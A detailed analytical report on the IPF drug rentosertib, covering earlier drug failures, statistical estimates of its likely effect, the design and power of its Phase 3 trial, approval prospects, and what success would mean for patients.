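Nobody died in FLORA, and side effects were about as common with ziritaxestat as with placebo. In ISABELA, 8.9% of patients on the higher dose died, compared with 5.5% on placebo (hazard ratio 1.8, 95% confidence interval 1.1 to 3.0). The difference may overstate the danger, because the committee reviewed the data every few months and stopped the trials when the imbalance was worrying, which is more likely to happen when chance has exaggerated it. Stopping was still reasonable, since the drug had no visible benefit.

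FLORA was too small and short to reveal the difference in death rates seen in ISABELA, where there were 8.6 deaths per 100 patients per year on the higher dose and 5.1 on placebo. At those rates, 17 patients followed for 12 weeks would have an average of 0.34 deaths on the drug and 0.20 without it, so the most likely count is zero in both cases.

Rentosertib has the same problem. If all 54 patients on the drug had completed 12 weeks, they would have provided about 12 patient-years, enough to expect perhaps one death at either rate. Another disadvantage is that liver problems were already among the main reasons patients stopped taking rentosertib in the first three months.

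Liver damage has ended the development of an effective IPF drug before. *Beyond attenuation*, a review of IPF drug targets, describes BMS-986020, which significantly slowed the loss of FVC over 26 weeks. Its developer stopped the Phase 2 trial early because patients had raised liver enzymes and three developed inflamed gallbladders. The company later developed admilparant, a second drug for the same target. A safety problem can therefore come from the particular molecule, and other drugs may still be able to use the same target.

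An early trial can miss problems caused by combining drugs. FLORA excluded patients on nintedanib, but about a third of ISABELA patients took it. Phase 1 studies show that ziritaxestat raises nintedanib levels in the blood, which may have made nintedanib's side effects worse. In ISABELA 2, diarrhoea led to lower nintedanib doses in 22.5% of those on the higher dose of ziritaxestat and 8.8% of those on placebo. The rentosertib trial did better by allowing older drugs from the start, which revealed a possible problem with nintedanib early.

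### Benefits that fade

Some drugs look helpful for a few weeks and then stop helping. The clearest example is pamufetinib, the kinase blocker that did no better than standard treatment in patients whose scarring had progressed. *Pamufetinib (TAS-115) for chronic fibrosing interstitial lung diseases with a progressive phenotype* reports that patients on the higher dose held their FVC fairly steady until week 10, which would have looked promising in a ten-week trial. By week 26, their rate of loss was 158 mL, compared with 64 mL in the control group.

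The cause of the reversal is uncertain. Patients may have lowered or skipped doses as side effects built up, or the drug may have helped at first and done harm later. The patients also had several kinds of scarring disease, not only IPF. But the reversal came at about 12 weeks, when the rentosertib trial ended, so that trial's data cannot rule out a similar reversal.

A longer trial allows more time to see whether benefits fade or harms emerge, but it does not rule out a chance result. PRAISE lasted 48 weeks, and its result still shrank in later testing.

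### Results that improve the record

The five drugs in the table are not a fair sample of those companies have tried. Nintedanib's Phase 2 trial had more than 400 patients and lasted a year, and its promising result held up in INPULSIS. An early hint of benefit from inhaled treprostinil also held up in both TETON trials.

Admilparant may be another success, but at best a partial one until Bristol Myers Squibb publishes the size of the effect. It blocks a receptor for LPA, the molecule that ziritaxestat reduced. In its Phase 2 trial, 60 mg twice a day slowed the loss of FVC over 26 weeks and 30 mg did not. In the Phase 3 results of October 2026, 60 mg worked again but 120 mg did not. The two positive results at 60 mg suggest that LPA was not a hopeless target. The failure at 120 mg is a reason to be wary of reading too much into the order of the doses, as Insilico does when it calls rentosertib's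 effect dose-dependent.

Other drugs failed before they had a promising Phase 2 result for later trials to test. *Design of a phase II randomised, double-blind, placebo-controlled, dose-finding trial* reports that BBT-877, another autotaxin blocker, missed its main goal in Phase 2. Such failures lower the field's success rate, but they are weak evidence about a drug that has already had a good Phase 2 result.

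### What to expect of rentosertib

A success rate based on so few drugs is nearly useless. One success among the five drugs in the table is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%. Adding nintedanib, treprostinil and admilparant makes it four successes out of eight, with a range of 16% to 84%. Even these ranges assume that the drugs are comparable, although they have different targets and their trials differed in size and length.

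The record is more useful for estimating the size of an effect. The four drugs in the table with a later FVC figure had an average advantage of 32 mL, with a spread (standard deviation) of about 45 mL. One can combine this with rentosertib's own result, 119 mL with a standard error of about 61 mL, by giving more weight to the less uncertain number:

(32/45² + 119/61²) ÷ (1/45² + 1/61²) ≈ 63 mL

Adding nintedanib and treprostinil to the earlier drugs raises the estimate to about 85 mL. Neither figure is a forecast, because the calculation treats a 12-week difference as if it would last a year and ignores patients who cannot tolerate the drug. The result also depends heavily on which earlier drugs are included. Still, the calculation supports reducing the 119 mL by roughly a third to a half before considering side effects.

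An effect of 63 to 85 mL would still be worthwhile, since nerandomilast was approved with an effect of 69 mL. A lasting gain in FVC is much less plausible. Average FVC rose slightly over 12 weeks in patients on ziritaxestat, bexotegrast and nerandomilast, but only nerandomilast later succeeded, and its gain was the smallest of the three.

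## What will the Phase 3 trial settle, and when?

The Phase 3 trial, GENESIS-IPF-3, should show whether rentosertib slows the loss of FVC over a year, if the true effect is about 90 mL or more. Insilico expects the first results in December 2029. With 320 patients, the trial could easily miss an effect as small as nerandomilast's, and it is far too small to show whether the drug prolongs life. All its centres are in China, so American and European regulators would probably want another trial.

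### The design

Insilico Medicine announced in July 2026 that 47 Chinese centres would enrol patients and randomly assign them to once-daily rentosertib or placebo for 52 weeks. Neither the patients nor their doctors will know who is taking the drug. Insilico Medicine (2026) reported the first dosing on 9 September. In another release, Insilico Medicine (2026) calls the trial "global", which is wrong if it means patients will come from several countries.

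Insilico Medicine plans to give 60 mg of rentosertib to 192 patients and placebo to 128, a ratio of three to two, according to its half-year results presentation, *2026年中期业绩发布会* (2026). This ratio provides more information about side effects than equal groups would, and patients may be more willing to join if they have a better chance of getting the drug.

The limits on age, FVC and diffusing capacity are the same as in the Phase 2a trial. Patients must also blow out more than 70% of their FVC in the first second, which excludes people with badly narrowed airways.

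Patients may stay on stable antifibrotic treatment. The presentation gives no limit on how many may do so, whereas *Bexotegrast for Treatment of Idiopathic Pulmonary fibrosis BEACON IPF Study Protocol* (Wuyts, 2026) describes a 70% cap. The share matters because most of the FVC gain in the Phase 2a trial came from patients not taking an older antifibrotic. If nearly everyone in Phase 3 takes one, the trial will mainly test whether rentosertib adds to existing treatment, and the earlier evidence for that was the weakest.

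GENESIS-IPF-3 tests only one dose, 60 mg, so it cannot show whether a lower dose would be nearly as effective and less harmful to the liver. Companies usually compare doses in a few hundred patients in Phase 2b. BEACON-IPF, for example, was designed to compare two doses of bexotegrast in its first patients and take one forward. Insilico Medicine (2026) said on an earnings call that the Chinese regulator had let it skip Phase 2b because of rentosertib's "remarkable efficacy". Insilico chose the 60 mg dose based on results from a group of 18 patients.

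Neither the July announcement nor the presentation describes how doctors will monitor patients' livers. The presentation's list of abbreviations includes hepatitis B and an antibody that shows past infection, so the full entry rules probably involve a hepatitis B test. Patients will almost certainly have regular blood tests, given the liver problems in Phase 2a, but the documents don't give the frequency of those tests or the rules for stopping the drug.

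### What the trial measures

The July announcement gives the primary endpoint as the annual rate of decline in FVC, and the August presentation gives it as the change in FVC at week 52. These can produce different results because researchers estimate a rate by fitting a line through all of a patient's breathing tests, but calculate a change by comparing the last test with the first.

The choice of method matters if rentosertib raises FVC early on and then does nothing more. Suppose the drug group is 100 mL ahead of the placebo group by week 12 and keeps that lead. The difference in change at week 52 is then 100 mL. But a straight line fitted to tests at the start and at weeks 12, 24, 36 and 52 would give a difference of only about 78 mL a year, because the lead stops growing after week 12. If the drug slows the decline steadily, both methods give the same answer.

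The main secondary endpoint is the time until a patient's disease first progresses. Insilico Medicine's *英矽智能首款AI药物进入III期临床研究* (2026), the Chinese announcement of the trial, adds quality-of-life questionnaires and diffusing capacity, which will be a useful check on FVC. According to Proffitt's *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026), the company will also measure proteins in patients' blood. These measurements should show whether the fall in collagen markers recurs.

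Good measurements will be harder to get with so many centres, each enrolling about seven patients on average. The lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, said in the July announcement that the centres would need to keep their data consistent.

### How large an effect could it detect?

The answer depends on how much patients differ from one another in the FVC they lose over a year. FIBRONEER-IPF, the nerandomilast trial, provides an estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the 18 mg dose ran from 30 to 107 mL, which implies a standard error of about 19.6 mL. With about 392 patients in each group, the standard deviation between patients was:

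19.6 ÷ √(1/392 + 1/392) ≈ 275 mL

The same calculation for the two INPULSIS trials gives roughly 270 to 290 mL.

Researchers usually want a trial to have at least 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the drug works as well as they assume. This requires a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors. For GENESIS-IPF-3, that is:

2.8 × 275 × √(1/192 + 1/128) ≈ 88 mL

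The required effect would fall to 80 mL if the standard deviation were 250 mL and rise to 96 mL if it were 300 mL. With two equal groups of 160, it would be 86 mL, so the uneven split makes very little difference.

The table shows the chance of a statistically significant benefit for several true effects, assuming a standard deviation of 275 mL and complete data:

| True effect over a year (mL) | Comparable result | Chance of a significant benefit |
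|---|---|---|
| 0 | No effect | 2.5% |
| 45 | Nerandomilast 9 mg | 30% |
| 63 | Lower estimate for rentosertib, based on earlier drugs | 52% |
| 69 | Nerandomilast 18 mg | 59% |
| 85 | Higher estimate for rentosertib, based on earlier drugs | 77% |
| 94 | Nintedanib, INPULSIS-2 | 85% |
| 119 | Rentosertib's difference from placebo in Phase 2a | 97% |
| 125 | Nintedanib, INPULSIS-1 | 98% |

The trial is therefore large enough if rentosertib works as well as nintedanib did in patients on no other drug. If rentosertib works only as well as nerandomilast, the trial has about a two in five chance of failing. Insilico would need about 520 patients for 80% power to detect an effect of 69 mL.

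Patients who stop treatment early could reduce the trial's chance of success. Suppose rentosertib prevents the loss of 100 mL in people who keep taking it, but a third of the group stops early, as in Phase 2a, and gets no benefit. The average effect across everyone assigned to the drug would be 67 mL, and the chance of success would fall from 89% to 57%.

The way the researchers count deaths also affects the width of the confidence interval. ZEPHYRUS-1, the failed pamrevlumab trial, had slightly more patients than GENESIS-IPF-3 will have, but its confidence interval was about twice as wide as the one this calculation gives. Its analysis counted deaths as poor outcomes, which makes patients' results vary much more. Insilico has not said in its announcements how it will handle deaths or missing tests.

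Insilico's results presentation may lead investors to expect a larger effect. In it, the company compares rentosertib's 12-week gain with other drugs' results at 12 to 52 weeks and concludes that rentosertib did better. For the placebo group, it uses the older figure, a loss of 62.3 mL, which excludes one outlier according to a footnote, as the earlier arithmetic suggested. If the true advantage were 161 mL, as this figure implies, a trial of 320 patients would almost certainly detect it.

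Rentosertib could still work even if the trial fails. If patients on the drug lose 50 mL less than those on placebo, the confidence interval will run from about −12 to 112 mL, which includes both no effect and an effect as large as nintedanib's. A successful trial could also overestimate the benefit. If the true effect is 69 mL, only observed differences above about 62 mL will be statistically significant, and those will average about 90 mL.

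A lasting gain would be easier to recognise. The trial should measure the average change in the rentosertib group to within about 39 mL, so if patients really gain 98 mL and keep it for a year, the trial will show it clearly.

### The timetable

Proffitt reports the dates that Insilico gave at a press briefing in July 2026:

| Step | Planned date |
|---|---|
| Last patient enrolled | November 2028 |
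| First results | December 2029 |
| Application for approval | March 2030 |
| Approval | September 2030 |

The same article says the first patient would enrol by September 2025. This must be an error for 2026, since the briefing took place ten months after that date and the first dosing was in September 2026.

The enrolment target looks realistic. In the Phase 2a trial, 22 centres enrolled 71 patients in about 11 months. At the same rate per centre, 47 centres would need about 23 months to enrol 320 patients, and Insilico has allowed 26 months. Recruitment could still slow if patients prefer a newly approved drug to a 40% chance of placebo. The American trial of rentosertib was still recruiting after 21 months, with a target of only 40 patients.

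The later dates leave less room for delay. A patient who enrols in November 2028 will finish treatment in November 2029, so the company would have about a month to collect, check and analyse the last data. A few weeks' delay in enrolment would push the results into 2030.

Patients who finish the 52 weeks can choose to take rentosertib in a long-term extension until Insilico applies for approval. The extension will show whether new side effects appear in the second or third year. It will provide weaker evidence of benefit, because it has no placebo group and patients who are doing badly are less likely to continue.

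### What it cannot settle

**Survival.** At a death rate of about 7% a year, nine of the 128 patients on placebo would die during the trial. If rentosertib cut that rate by a third, about nine of the 192 patients on the drug would die. With so few deaths, chance could easily hide or exaggerate the drug's effect. A trial would need about 190 deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-third reduction, which means following more than 3,000 patients for a year.

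Time to disease progression will be more informative because more patients will have an event. If Insilico defines progression much as the treprostinil trials defined clinical worsening, and rentosertib works as well as treprostinil did, the chance of a significant result is roughly 60%.

The trial should measure common side effects fairly well, but it could miss rare ones. If a tenth of patients on rentosertib stop because of liver problems, the estimate will be accurate to within about four percentage points. But if the drug causes liver failure in one patient in 1,000, there is an 83% chance that none of the 192 patients taking it will have liver failure. Even if the trial finds no cases of a particular harm, the true rate could be as high as about one in 64.

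GENESIS-IPF-3 can show only the effect of adding rentosertib, not that it is better than nintedanib, pirfenidone or nerandomilast, because the trial does not assign anyone to take one of those drugs instead. Insilico's founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, nevertheless spoke at the briefing of what would follow "if we outperform the standard of care".

If half the patients take an older drug, the estimated effect of rentosertib in that half will have a margin of error of about 87 mL. The trial could therefore show that rentosertib works overall but leave doctors unsure whether it helps people who already take nintedanib.

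**Effects outside China.** There is no strong reason to think that a drug that slows scarring in Chinese patients would fail elsewhere. In INPULSIS, placebo patients in Asia lost FVC about as fast as those in other regions. But side effects can vary with genes, body weight, other illnesses and medicines, and background treatment differs between countries. A trial in one country cannot measure how much these differences matter.

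### Approval in China

In May 2025, the drug review centre of China's regulator added rentosertib to its list of breakthrough therapies. This status gives a company more advice from the regulator and lets it apply for a priority review. A priority review has a target of 130 working days, or about six months, compared with 200 for a standard one. Insilico plans to apply in March 2030 and win approval that September, so it seems to be assuming a priority review with no long pauses for questions.

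Breakthrough status is based on early evidence and does not mean the regulator has accepted that the drug works. The regulator can still reject the drug if the Phase 3 results are weak or the liver problems are serious.

### Approval in the United States and Europe

The FDA gave Insilico's rentosertib orphan drug designation for IPF in February 2023, before the Phase 2a trial had enrolled anyone. The designation is for drugs that treat diseases affecting fewer than 200,000 Americans. It brings tax credits, relief from some fees and, if the FDA approves the drug, seven years in which no other company can sell the same drug for the same disease. These benefits encourage companies to develop treatments for rarer diseases, but the designation does not lower the standard of proof for approval.

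The FDA can approve a drug on foreign data alone, but the company must show that the results apply to American patients and medical practice. In 2022 the agency turned down sintilimab, a lung cancer drug whose main trial took place entirely in China, and recommended a trial in several countries. It has been more flexible about rare cancers with few treatments. IPF already has three approved drugs in the United States, so rentosertib's position is closer to sintilimab's.

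Insilico would therefore probably need a trial that includes American patients, and none of its current trials could serve. The larger American trial that Citeline mentioned cannot start while the company's FDA application for testing the pill is inactive. The company can reactivate the application by submitting a new trial plan, and can resume testing 30 days later unless the FDA objects. Finding the money and patients for a large trial would take much longer.

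European regulators can also accept a single main trial, but they expect its results to be especially convincing and to apply to European patients. A small trial is less likely to meet that standard. An effect of 69 mL in GENESIS-IPF-3 would have a p-value of about 0.03, which passes the usual threshold of 0.05 but is not especially convincing. The account of the pill in Insilico Medicine's 2026 interim report mentions no trial in Europe.

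If Insilico waits for the Chinese results before starting an international trial, that trial probably could not begin before 2030. With two years to enrol patients, a year of treatment and about a year for analysis and review, approval in the United States or Europe would be unlikely before 2034. The company could save several years by starting sooner, but it would have to pay for a large trial before knowing whether the drug works.

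Insilico is also developing an inhaled version, which the Chinese regulator cleared for human trials in April 2026. The company reports that inhalation exposes the lungs to about 50 times as much of the drug as the blood, which might spare the liver. The inhaled version will need its own trials, and success with the pill would not show that inhaling the drug works.

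## What would success mean for patients?

If rentosertib works, it will most likely slow the loss of lung function, as the approved drugs do. That would probably postpone some deaths, but few patients would feel better. A halt to the disease or a lasting gain in FVC would help patients much more, but both are less likely. Even on Insilico's timetable, the drug cannot reach Chinese pharmacies before late 2030, so people diagnosed today have to rely mainly on other treatments.

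### Slower decline, a halt or a lasting gain

The approved drugs only slow the decline, meaning that patients still lose FVC, but less than they would have without treatment. A drug would halt the disease if average FVC stayed level for years, apart from the small loss that comes with age. It would produce a lasting gain if FVC rose and was still above its starting point years later.

The table follows an imaginary patient who starts with an FVC of 2,500 mL and would lose 200 mL a year untreated. It is an illustration rather than a forecast, and it assumes that today's drugs halve the loss, as nintedanib did in INPULSIS, and that a gain would be about 100 mL, as in the Phase 2a trial of rentosertib.

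| Outcome | FVC after 1 year (mL) | After 2 years (mL) | After 3 years (mL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 2,300 | 2,100 | 1,900 |
| Slower decline: 100 mL lost a year | 2,400 | 2,300 | 2,200 |
| Halt | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Lasting gain of 100 mL | 2,600 | 2,600 | 2,600 |
| Brief gain: 100 mL in 12 weeks, then 100 mL lost a year | 2,523 | 2,423 | 2,323 |

Slower decline gives patients more time. The untreated patient falls to 1,900 mL after three years, while the treated patient takes six years to reach that level.

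A year-long trial could give too hopeful a picture, as the last row shows. This patient ends the first year slightly above the starting point, which the trial would record as an improvement, but is almost 180 mL below it two years later. The early gain would still be useful, because it would delay every later stage of the disease by a little over a year.

Results from earlier IPF drugs suggested that rentosertib's true effect is roughly 63 to 85 mL a year. In this example, that would leave the patient with about 2,090 to 2,155 mL after three years, slightly less than the figure in the row for slower decline.

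Many patients will already be taking an antifibrotic, so a second drug has less decline left to prevent. If a patient with an FVC of 2,500 mL loses 100 mL a year on nintedanib, and adding rentosertib halves that loss, FVC after three years will be 2,350 mL instead of 2,200 mL. Patients also don't decline at a steady rate, and an acute exacerbation can erase years of benefit in a week.

### How much change matters?

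du Bois, Weycker and colleagues (2011), in *Forced vital capacity in patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, estimated the smallest change in FVC that matters to a person with IPF. They used data from 1,156 trial patients and compared changes in FVC with changes in patients' general health, and with hospital stays and deaths. Their answer was 2 to 6 percentage points of the predicted value.

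If a healthy person of the imaginary patient's age and build would have an FVC of 3,300 mL, one percentage point is 33 mL and the range is 66 to 198 mL. The average gain of 98 mL on rentosertib falls within that range.

The estimate is based partly on hospital stays and deaths, not only on what patients notice, so it does not mean the average patient on rentosertib felt better.

### How FVC relates to the risk of death

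*Decline in forced vital capacity as a surrogate for mortality* (Maher, Stowasser and colleagues) measured the link between falling FVC and death in 2,583 people from trials of nintedanib, some with IPF and some with other scarring lung diseases. The risk of death over 52 weeks was 79% higher (hazard ratio 1.79, 95% confidence interval 1.57 to 2.03) for each additional five percentage points of predicted FVC that patients lost per year, and 24% higher for each five points by which their current FVC was lower.

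The first of these figures gives a rough idea of what slower decline might be worth. Halving the imaginary patient's loss saves 100 mL a year, or about three points:

1.79^(−3/5) ≈ 0.71

Slower decline would lower the risk of death by about 29%. If 7% of untreated patients die each year, roughly the rate in trials, about 20 in 100 would die within three years. About 14 would die if decline slowed, and about 10 if it stopped.

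These numbers are based on the assumption that a drug's effect on FVC carries over fully to survival. The hazard ratio for death in the INPULSIS trials of nintedanib was 0.70, which seems to support this, but the confidence interval was wide. The result is also not independent confirmation, because Maher and colleagues' analysis included the INPULSIS patients.

Even small losses of lung function help predict a patient's outlook. In *Changes in Lung Function and Mortality Risk*, Oldham, Neely and colleagues (2025) followed 1,001 American patients for a median of just over three years. After a patient's FVC had fallen by at least two points, the risk of death or a lung transplant was 1.8 times as high as before such a fall. It was 2.3 times as high after a fall of at least five points, and 2.7 times after ten. The same loss was a worse sign if it happened over six months rather than a year.

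Changes in FVC over three months, about the length of the rentosertib trial, also help to predict death. *The future of clinical trials in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* describes an analysis of 1,819 trial patients in which each 2.5% fall in FVC over three months was associated with a 15% higher risk of death. The 2.5% is relative to the patient's own FVC, so it is about 63 mL for someone with an FVC of 2,500 mL. A fall of 5.7% in three months predicted death about as accurately as a fall of 10% in a year.

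By that measure, a true advantage of 119 mL for rentosertib would correspond to about a 23% lower risk of death. But the association comes from comparing patients with one another, and nobody knows whether a rise in FVC caused by this drug would lower the risk in the same way.

FVC also predicts death only moderately well. *Changes in lung function and exercise capacity are strong predictors of mortality* covers 1,229 Korean patients, 88% of whom took an antifibrotic. The change in FVC over 12 months was the best single predictor, with an accuracy score of 0.676, meaning that given one patient who died and one who survived, it would identify the one who died about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

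### Why a better FVC may not mean a longer life

A fast decline in FVC may be a sign of aggressive disease without being the cause of death. If so, a drug could improve FVC, perhaps by reducing swelling, without prolonging life.

Acute exacerbations are a second reason for doubt. *Acute Exacerbation and Decline in Forced Vital Capacity* (2017) covers 1,132 patients who took placebo in six trials. Those who had an exacerbation were about ten times as likely to die as those who did not (hazard ratio 10.3, 95% confidence interval 5.7 to 18.7). Compared with patients who lost less than five percentage points of predicted FVC, those who lost 15 or more had about six times the risk of death, and those who lost 10 to 15 had twice the risk.

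In that analysis, patients who lost five to ten points were no more likely to die than those who lost less. This conflicts with other results, including du Bois and colleagues' finding that a fall of 5 to 10% over 24 weeks more than doubled the risk of death in the following year. The 2017 analysis counted a loss at any time during the trial and adjusted for exacerbations. If exacerbations cause both a moderate fall in FVC and many of the deaths, adjusting for them weakens the measured link between FVC loss and death. The disagreement matters because most of the losses that antifibrotics prevent are moderate.

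A drug can clearly protect FVC but do little to keep patients out of hospital, as nerandomilast did in the FIBRONEER-IPF trial. Oldham and colleagues report that, over the full follow-up, 29.6% of patients on 18 mg died or lost more than ten points of predicted FVC, compared with 38.9% on placebo, a statistically significant difference. The share who died or went into hospital with a breathing problem was almost the same in both groups, at 21.4% on the drug and 23.9% on placebo.

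Some patients also die of causes that an antifibrotic would not prevent. In the placebo group of that trial, 10.7% of patients died, but only 6.4% died of a respiratory cause. A drug that prevented a third of respiratory deaths and no others would prevent only about a fifth of all deaths.

A drug's harms could also cancel part of its benefit. Griffin (2026), in *The Arising — November 10, 2026*, a doctor's newsletter, reports that three patients on the highest dose of rentosertib had an exacerbation that put them in hospital. One patient on placebo had an exacerbation that did not need hospital care. If the drug had no effect on exacerbations, chance would put at least three of these four patients in the rentosertib group about a third of the time, so this is weak evidence of harm. Still, the highest-dose group had the best average FVC but did not have fewer exacerbations, the events most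 closely tied to death.

Regulators have accepted FVC despite these doubts. According to Karimi-Shah, the FDA approved pirfenidone and nintedanib based on FVC, although nobody had established it as a surrogate for a benefit that matters to patients. Rentosertib could therefore be approved without anyone knowing whether it prolongs life.

### What patients ask for

Patients mostly describe what they want in terms of daily life. The European Lung Foundation's *What matters most in pulmonary fibrosis care* (2025) lists priorities that patients, carers and health workers across Europe chose together. The list includes lung function, but also breathlessness, cough, weight, sudden worsening, side effects, anxiety, and the ability to manage everyday tasks and do enjoyable things.

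*Patient experiences of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF) in China* (2026) is more relevant to the country where rentosertib may first go on sale. Patients interviewed at several Chinese centres said cough and breathlessness troubled them most. They also described effects on their sleep, eating, social lives and finances.

As the disease advances, a person can become breathless while showering, dressing, eating or talking on the phone, according to the Pulmonary Fibrosis Foundation's guide *You've reached the right place*. Some people cough up to 200 times a day, and fatigue is among the heaviest burdens.

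A drug could meet its FVC target without improving any of this. The approved drugs have had little measurable effect on symptoms, which may be one reason so many people don't take them. Graham, Bisson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 90 patients for *Perspectives of people living with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* and found that the most common reason for not starting an antifibrotic was waiting for symptoms to get worse.

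Patients can reasonably put off taking a painkiller, but not a drug that only prevents further loss. The imaginary patient who waits a year to start treatment loses 200 mL instead of 100 mL, and today's drugs will not restore the difference. Hope also matters to patients, and 78% of the treated people in the survey agreed that their antifibrotic gave them hope.

If rentosertib eases coughing, as the two-point improvement in the Phase 2a trial may indicate, patients might value that more than an extra 50 mL of FVC. People also find it easier to keep taking a drug when they can feel it working. The quality-of-life questionnaires in the Phase 3 trial will therefore matter almost as much to patients as the breathing tests.

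### Combined with other drugs, or instead of them

By the time rentosertib could be approved, many patients will probably be taking nerandomilast, inhaled treprostinil or both. Sean Fortier told Malcom that the most obvious next step is to test those two together, because laboratory experiments suggest that their effects on fibroblasts are additive. Rentosertib would then need to improve a combination that may already work fairly well, but its Phase 2a trial tested it only alone or with nintedanib or pirfenidone.

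Side effects will limit which drugs patients can combine. Most patients who take nintedanib and nerandomilast together get diarrhoea, and rentosertib can cause it too. Adding rentosertib as a third drug would be hard on people who are already losing weight from the disease. The liver problems are a bigger obstacle to combining rentosertib with nintedanib, and doctors may avoid that pair unless the Phase 3 results are reassuring.

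Regular blood tests would be manageable for most patients. Pirfenidone's US label already includes a schedule of liver tests, monthly for the first six months and every three months after that. Such a schedule protects patients from damage that builds up slowly and heals when they stop the drug, but not from sudden liver failure. Frequent tests are also a burden for a breathless person who lives hours from a hospital.

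People who cannot tolerate the older drugs could have the most to gain, but only if they can tolerate rentosertib, which many patients in the Phase 2a trial could not. They would take it alone, as the patients with the largest average FVC gain in that trial did. Rentosertib might suit someone who stopped pirfenidone because of nausea or a rash, but it may harm the liver, so someone who stopped nintedanib because of raised liver enzymes would be a poor candidate.

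This group also has more choices than it did when Insilico began the trial in 2023. Nerandomilast is fairly easy to tolerate on its own. Lowering the dose of an older drug may be another option. AJMC reported in October 2026 that, in ordinary care, the disease did not progress significantly faster in patients who reduced their dose than in those who stayed on the full dose. This kind of comparison can miss a modest difference, but for many people a reduced dose is probably better than none.

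### Price and access

China will probably be the first country to approve rentosertib, if any does. Insilico has not announced a price. How much Chinese patients pay will depend largely on whether the drug joins the national insurance list, for which the government negotiates prices once a year. In recent years, only drugs approved by the middle of the year could enter that year's negotiations. If the same schedule holds, a drug approved in September 2030 would miss the 2030 round, and insurance would not cover it until January 2032.

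The older drugs, pirfenidone and nintedanib, each had an American list price of around $95,000 a year at launch, before discounts. Generic pirfenidone went on sale in the United States in 2022, and cheaper versions of nintedanib should become more common as its patents expire. Chinese companies already make their own pirfenidone.

Cheap older drugs are good for patients but make it harder for Insilico to sell a new one. An insurer will want to know what a costly new drug adds, and may require patients to try a cheap one first. This is why Simon Cruwys, the pharmacologist Saintsing interviewed, expects the older drugs to be hard to displace.

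Cruwys's argument is strongest if rentosertib is about as good as nintedanib and does not add to it. It is weaker if the drug works in combination, because then it does not need to replace another drug. Most American patients have also never taken nintedanib or pirfenidone, so a new drug could find many users without drawing them from either. The rush for nerandomilast at Fortier's clinic, three years after generic pirfenidone arrived, suggests that doctors and patients will be interested in a drug that is easier to take. A lasting gain in FVC would defeat the argument, since no cheap drug offers one.

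Low prices for the older drugs could also improve survival more in the next few years than rentosertib will. A patient who cannot afford any antifibrotic would gain more from cheap nintedanib now than from a slightly better drug in 2032.

### People diagnosed now

A person diagnosed in December 2026 would wait almost four years for rentosertib to be approved in China if everything goes to plan, and more than seven in the United States or Europe. In the British records that Gonnelli and colleagues studied, 39% of patients were alive five years after diagnosis. At that rate, about half of the people diagnosed in December 2026 would be alive in September 2030, and only about a quarter in 2034. Better treatment since those records should improve the odds somewhat, and younger patients with mild disease have a better chance than average.

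Several other treatments are closer to patients than rentosertib. Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *Nerandomilast bei Lungenfibrose zugelassen* reports that the European Commission has approved nerandomilast, which is now an option in the European Union, the United States and Britain, although national insurers decide when to pay for it. The FDA should decide on inhaled treprostinil by late April 2027, and admilparant may follow. Nothing about rentosertib justifies delaying any of these treatments or a referral for a lung transplant.

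The Phase 3 trial is the most realistic way to get rentosertib before 2030, but only for people who can attend a centre in China. Even participants who start on placebo can take the drug after a year, in the trial's extension. The entry limits on forced vital capacity and diffusing capacity exclude people with the most advanced disease, who have the least time to wait.

Patients elsewhere can look for trials of other drugs. RENEW, a Phase 2 trial of the inhaled drug LTI-03, aims to enrol about 120 people in the United States, Britain, Australia, Poland and Germany, according to McCrear. In SURPASS-IPF everyone gets an active drug, but someone doing well on nerandomilast would have to stop taking it to join, which could leave them worse off. Trials offer close monitoring and sometimes early access to a good drug, but as past trials in this disease show, most of the drugs they test will not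 help.

Expanded access lets seriously ill people get an unapproved drug outside a trial. In the United States, the company must agree to supply the drug and the FDA must allow it, normally only for patients who have no satisfactory alternative and cannot join a trial. IPF has three approved drugs, so it is harder to argue that a patient has no alternative, though someone who could take none of them might qualify. Chinese law has a similar provision for hospitals running a trial. Insilico does not appear to have announced an expanded access programme in either country, and so little is known about the liver risk that taking rentosertib this way would be a gamble.
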